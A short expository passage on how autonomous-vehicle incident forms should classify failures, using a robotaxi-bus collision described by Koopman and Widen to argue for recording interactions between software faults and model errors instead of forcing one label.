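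Good records are of little use if the incident form forces a choice between "model error" and "software bug". Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus. It had detected the rear half, but its tracking system ignored that half and used the front instead. An investigator who filed this as a model error might order more training pictures of buses, although the detection had worked. Filing it as a software bug might lead to a corrected rule for buses without anyone asking which other long vehicles produce two detections.

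The label also affects later statistics. If every incident gets exactly one label, the database will record no interactions, however many occurred. A team could then cite the database in the next safety case as evidence that faults and model errors don't combine.

A better form has separate entries for what was wrong on each side of the interface, which safeguard should have prevented the harm, and why it didn't. It also has entries for whether the harm would still have happened without the fault, and whether it would have happened without the model error. If both answers are no, the incident goes to the person responsible for the interface, and neither team can close it alone.
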